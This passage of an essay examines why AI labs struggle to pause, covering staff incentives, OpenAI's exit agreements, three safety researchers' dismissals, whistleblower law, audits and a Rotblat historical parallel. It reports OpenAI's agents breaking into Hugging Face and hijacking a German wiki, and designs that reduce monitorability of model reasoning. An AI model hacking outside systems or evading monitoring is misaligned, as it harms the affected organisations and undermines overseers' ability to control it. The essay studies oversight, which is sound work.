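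So the board could dismiss a chief executive but could not make the staff accept it. A board that ordered a long halt to training would also need the staff to accept its decision. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum essay written after the crisis, predicted a backlash of similar size if a lab paused overnight. The pause would most affect the people who build the strongest models, who tend to have high status inside the lab and know the most that would be useful to a competitor. If they left, the paused lab would fall behind and its rivals would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

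The essay recommended warning staff well in advance, finding them other projects and offering paid leave, perhaps for years. Commenters added that labs should pay people in money that keeps its value when work stops, and that every employee could have a "pause role", a safety project to join if the lab halted. Others doubted this would be enough, since a lab would spend its savings keeping people idle while competitors trained new ones.

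In 2026 the labs' staff reacted more calmly than the essay warned they might. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have faced a revolt over its pauses, but these were short and partial, and the chief executives supported them. No board has yet ordered a pause that its chief executive opposed. A board that could point to a model breaking into other companies might have an easier case to make than OpenAI's directors had in 2023, when they told staff and the public little more than that Altman had not been candid.

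When a larger company owns a lab, people at the parent company can also refuse, as Google did when it turned down the DeepMind founders' bid for autonomy.

The 2023 letter also suggests that employees are very powerful when nearly all of them agree. That agreement would be hard to get for a pause, given how few employees signed even the much milder "Pacing the Frontier" statement. American labour law doesn't help much either. A union can make an employer bargain over pay and working conditions but generally not over business strategy. Supervisors have no legal right to unionise, which would probably exclude many research leads. A company may also permanently replace staff who strike over economic demands.

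### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped make the terms public. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Critics accused him of lying about what he knew. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

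The agreements could have kept people from acting on their concerns, because resigning in silence gives the public no warning. They also make it harder to judge how many researchers followed through, because someone who had privately decided to leave if OpenAI crossed some line, and then left, might have signed away the right to say so. The public record may therefore undercount kept promises at OpenAI before May 2024, though nobody can tell by how much.

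A month later more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked for better whistleblower protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That summer anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Five lawmakers led by Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether employee agreements had discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

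### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The three researchers say she also coined the term "pacing".

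The inquiry reportedly began with a September press article about Astra's design, which was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which recounts The Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

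OpenAI said it had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI had reason to be nervous about secrets, because weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging a room where its executives met.

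The researchers answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the article, which they said had damaged their own efforts to get labs to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. Each also answered a separate accusation or suspicion:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the rules for such an unprecedented investigation were still being written.
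- Balesni was negotiating with people outside OpenAI about keeping models monitorable. The letter says that he kept his managers informed, believed senior leaders supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

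Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the messages may no longer exist. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. Someone may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people who worked closely with critics.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right about the facts. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier now justified sudden dismissal, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. Written rules would take the company very little effort and make it easier to discipline people who do leak.

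### "We can't pause"

The US government could do more than any board or employee, because it could order every American lab to stop. On 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, Axios reported. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

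Bessent treated China's refusal as a fact, but the United States is not known to have offered China a verifiable pause and been turned down. He may be right that China would refuse. His position makes it much harder to find out, because labs that promise to stop if everyone else does must rely on a government to negotiate with foreign labs.

His remark did not forbid any company to stop, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models twelve days later. The administration also held companies responsible for their own mistakes. That same month, Bessent said OpenAI's management had to take responsibility for its agents' hacking (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Meanwhile, the labs were asking the government to set limits that would bind them all, so each side could say the other should act.

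### Shares and stock market listings

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which usually "vest", or become the employee's property, in stages. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. Leaving after one year means giving up $3 million, or $9 million if the share price has tripled by then. Resigning on principle therefore costs a researcher more when the lab is successful.

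OpenAI was valued at $86 billion in the share sale planned before Altman's dismissal and at $852 billion in May 2026. That October, it was seeking funding at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Shares worth $1 million at the first valuation would be worth about $10 million at the second and $16 million at the third, before accounting for any new shares issued. Sutskever, who left in 2024 to start his own AI company, testified that his OpenAI stake had grown from about $5 billion in November 2025 to about $7 billion six months later.

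The expected stock market listings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX give employees another reason to wait before urging caution, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and a listing would let them turn theirs into cash. A listing could also make it easier for some of them to speak out afterwards, since researchers who have sold their vested shares no longer need the lab to keep growing.

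An employee who quits usually loses only their own unvested shares, but a chief executive who pauses the whole lab may reduce the value of everyone's shares, including those of the staff whose support the pause needs. This is why commenters on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* wanted labs to pay more in cash and perhaps buy shares back from staff.

It is harder to show that money has changed anyone's decision. The employees who signed the 2023 letter stood to gain from rescuing the share sale, but many probably also liked Altman or believed the board had behaved unfairly. Kokotajlo risked his equity anyway, and Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. The shares create a strong incentive to stay and keep building, but we can't infer from them why a particular person stayed.

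### If the dangerous rival disappeared

The labs fear that a less careful competitor would take over if they stopped. That fear is reasonable up to a point, but nobody can test it while every lab has rivals. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, gives a rough idea of what happens when the feared rival drops out.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 as part of the British team. He had started working on the bomb because he feared Germany would build one and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year the head of the British team, James Chadwick, told him that Germany had given up its bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and left by Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He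 later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained why he thought his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right and put off any debate until after the first test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped once Germany was out of the race but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority. By his account, most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

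Historians have reasons to be careful with this story. Rotblat published it forty years after the events, and Martin Underwood, who studied his archive, found that some of the papers fitted it badly. Rotblat's memory is the main source for the often-repeated claim that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The official explanation for Rotblat's departure at the time was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Rotblat said that he and Chadwick had agreed on this as a cover story. That is plausible, but the worry was real, and it may have influenced his decision more than he later suggested.

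Even on a sceptical reading, almost all the other scientists carried on after Germany's failure removed the reason many of them had given for starting. The parallel with AI is loose, because the scientists were still at war with Japan, a reason to continue that no AI lab has, and most may not have known what Chadwick told Rotblat. But it suggests that people who join a race because they fear a rival can find other reasons to finish it, so a lab head's promise to stop once rivals do may be harder to keep than it looks today.

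### Warning signs that arrive by degrees

Rotblat received clear news on a particular day, but the conditions that people in AI have named tend to come about gradually, so there is seldom an obvious moment to act. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported this from a letter by members of Congress, which cited The New York Times.

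The executives were probably weighing one complaint among many against a known deadline, though their answer sounds bad now. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that there were signs a better system could have found, but it doesn't prove that the company would have caught the break-in in July, because it built the monitors afterward and knew what it was looking for.

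Monitoring is gradually getting worse, as Pachocki had warned. Korbak and colleagues proposed that as long as labs rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. Labs could follow this rule without agreeing on how much monitoring is enough. They would only have to judge whether a new design makes monitoring worse, which is much easier. But a strict version would forbid small losses that might be worth accepting, so managers would soon ask for exceptions.

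The managers who set a threshold can also change it. Anthropic did so when it dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI set out to do the same with its framework. In each case, the old rule was about to restrict the same people who were deciding whether it still made sense.

### Why people stick with a failing choice

Research on decision-making gives some reason to want somebody else to judge. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment in which 240 business students played an executive dividing up a company's research budget. Half first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million. The other half learned that a previous executive had made this choice. Staw then told each student, at random, that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and gave them another $20 million to split between the two.

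Students gave about $13 million of the new money to a division that had done badly if they had chosen it themselves, and about $9.4 million if someone else had. When the division had done well, both groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9 million.

Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing course of action when they are responsible for it, partly to justify the original decision. He called this escalating commitment. The struggling division may have needed more money, but that wouldn't explain the difference, because the need would have been the same for students who inherited the division.

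Later experiments have not always found the effect. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little support for it in similar experiments on advertising and product design decisions. A much larger review by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) did find that people tend to escalate their commitment when they were responsible for the first decision. So the effect is probably real but depends on the situation.

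Staw's experiment is an imperfect guide to AI labs, because his students were spending imaginary money and a lab whose revenue is soaring doesn't look like a failing division. The closest match is a founder who entered the race to make it safer and then sees it becoming more dangerous. Admitting that the plan has failed would mean admitting to having helped cause the danger. Doubling the safety budget while continuing to race would feel much better, and it may also be the right decision. The experiment only suggests that the founder is badly placed to tell, and that a director or evaluator who had no part in the original choice might judge it more impartially.

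### What whistleblower law can protect

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing an employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also bars them from using a contract to prevent such reports, which would rule out the most worrying use of agreements like OpenAI's. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

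These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law covers most employees who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks the whole AI race is reckless may struggle to identify a specific incident of that kind.

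The dismissals at OpenAI exposed a larger gap in legal protection. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, wrote that California law protects people who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not to the press or private groups. Nolan concluded that the three researchers probably would not qualify for protection. Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups anyway, though he said this did not make the firings right. His view is reasonable, since an employee who could legally give model designs to any outside organisation could do a lot of damage. But much of the expertise needed to assess a warning about AI is in organisations like METR and Redwood, and a worried researcher may want their opinion before going to the attorney general.

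No whistleblower law makes a company act on what it hears. A protected employee can keep their job and watch the training run continue.

### What outside audits can add

Independent audits can help with the problem of labs judging their own thresholds. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have one every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the audits only begin in 2028. If the task lengths that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about twelvefold in the thirteen months before then.

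The White House accord is faster but voluntary. President Trump signed it with AI companies on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Bessent said the country could not pause. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

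Audits depend heavily on what auditors are allowed to see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days inside the company. Nolan reported critics' complaints that METR had too little time and access. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from that promise. Auditors also have a reason to avoid offending a company that chooses and pays them.

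Even a well-informed auditor may lack the power to stop anything. When METR disagreed with Anthropic about an early warning threshold, it could tell the public but could not order a halt. An audit would make it harder to claim that nobody knew a trigger had been reached, but it would do much less to reduce the pressure that comes from owning shares or facing competitors.

### What publicity can do

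Public attention has the best record of changing a company's conduct quickly. OpenAI abandoned its exit terms within days of the first reports, after using them for years. Attention works well when the fault is simple and the company can fix it cheaply. Stopping a training run for months is neither simple nor cheap, and most readers can't tell whether a lab has repaired its monitoring.

Publicity also depends on somebody finding out what happened. Nolan wrote that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but disclosed this only after independent researchers did. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. By then, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike journalists and ordinary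 members of Congress, both can compel companies to hand over documents.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has had limited success in getting information from AI companies by asking for it. In September he told OpenAI and Anthropic that their unwillingness to provide information he had requested was "deeply concerning", according to his office. On 29 October he and other House Democrats sent Altman eleven more sets of questions, many of them about the three dismissals. They also complained that OpenAI's previous reply had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, Constantin reported.
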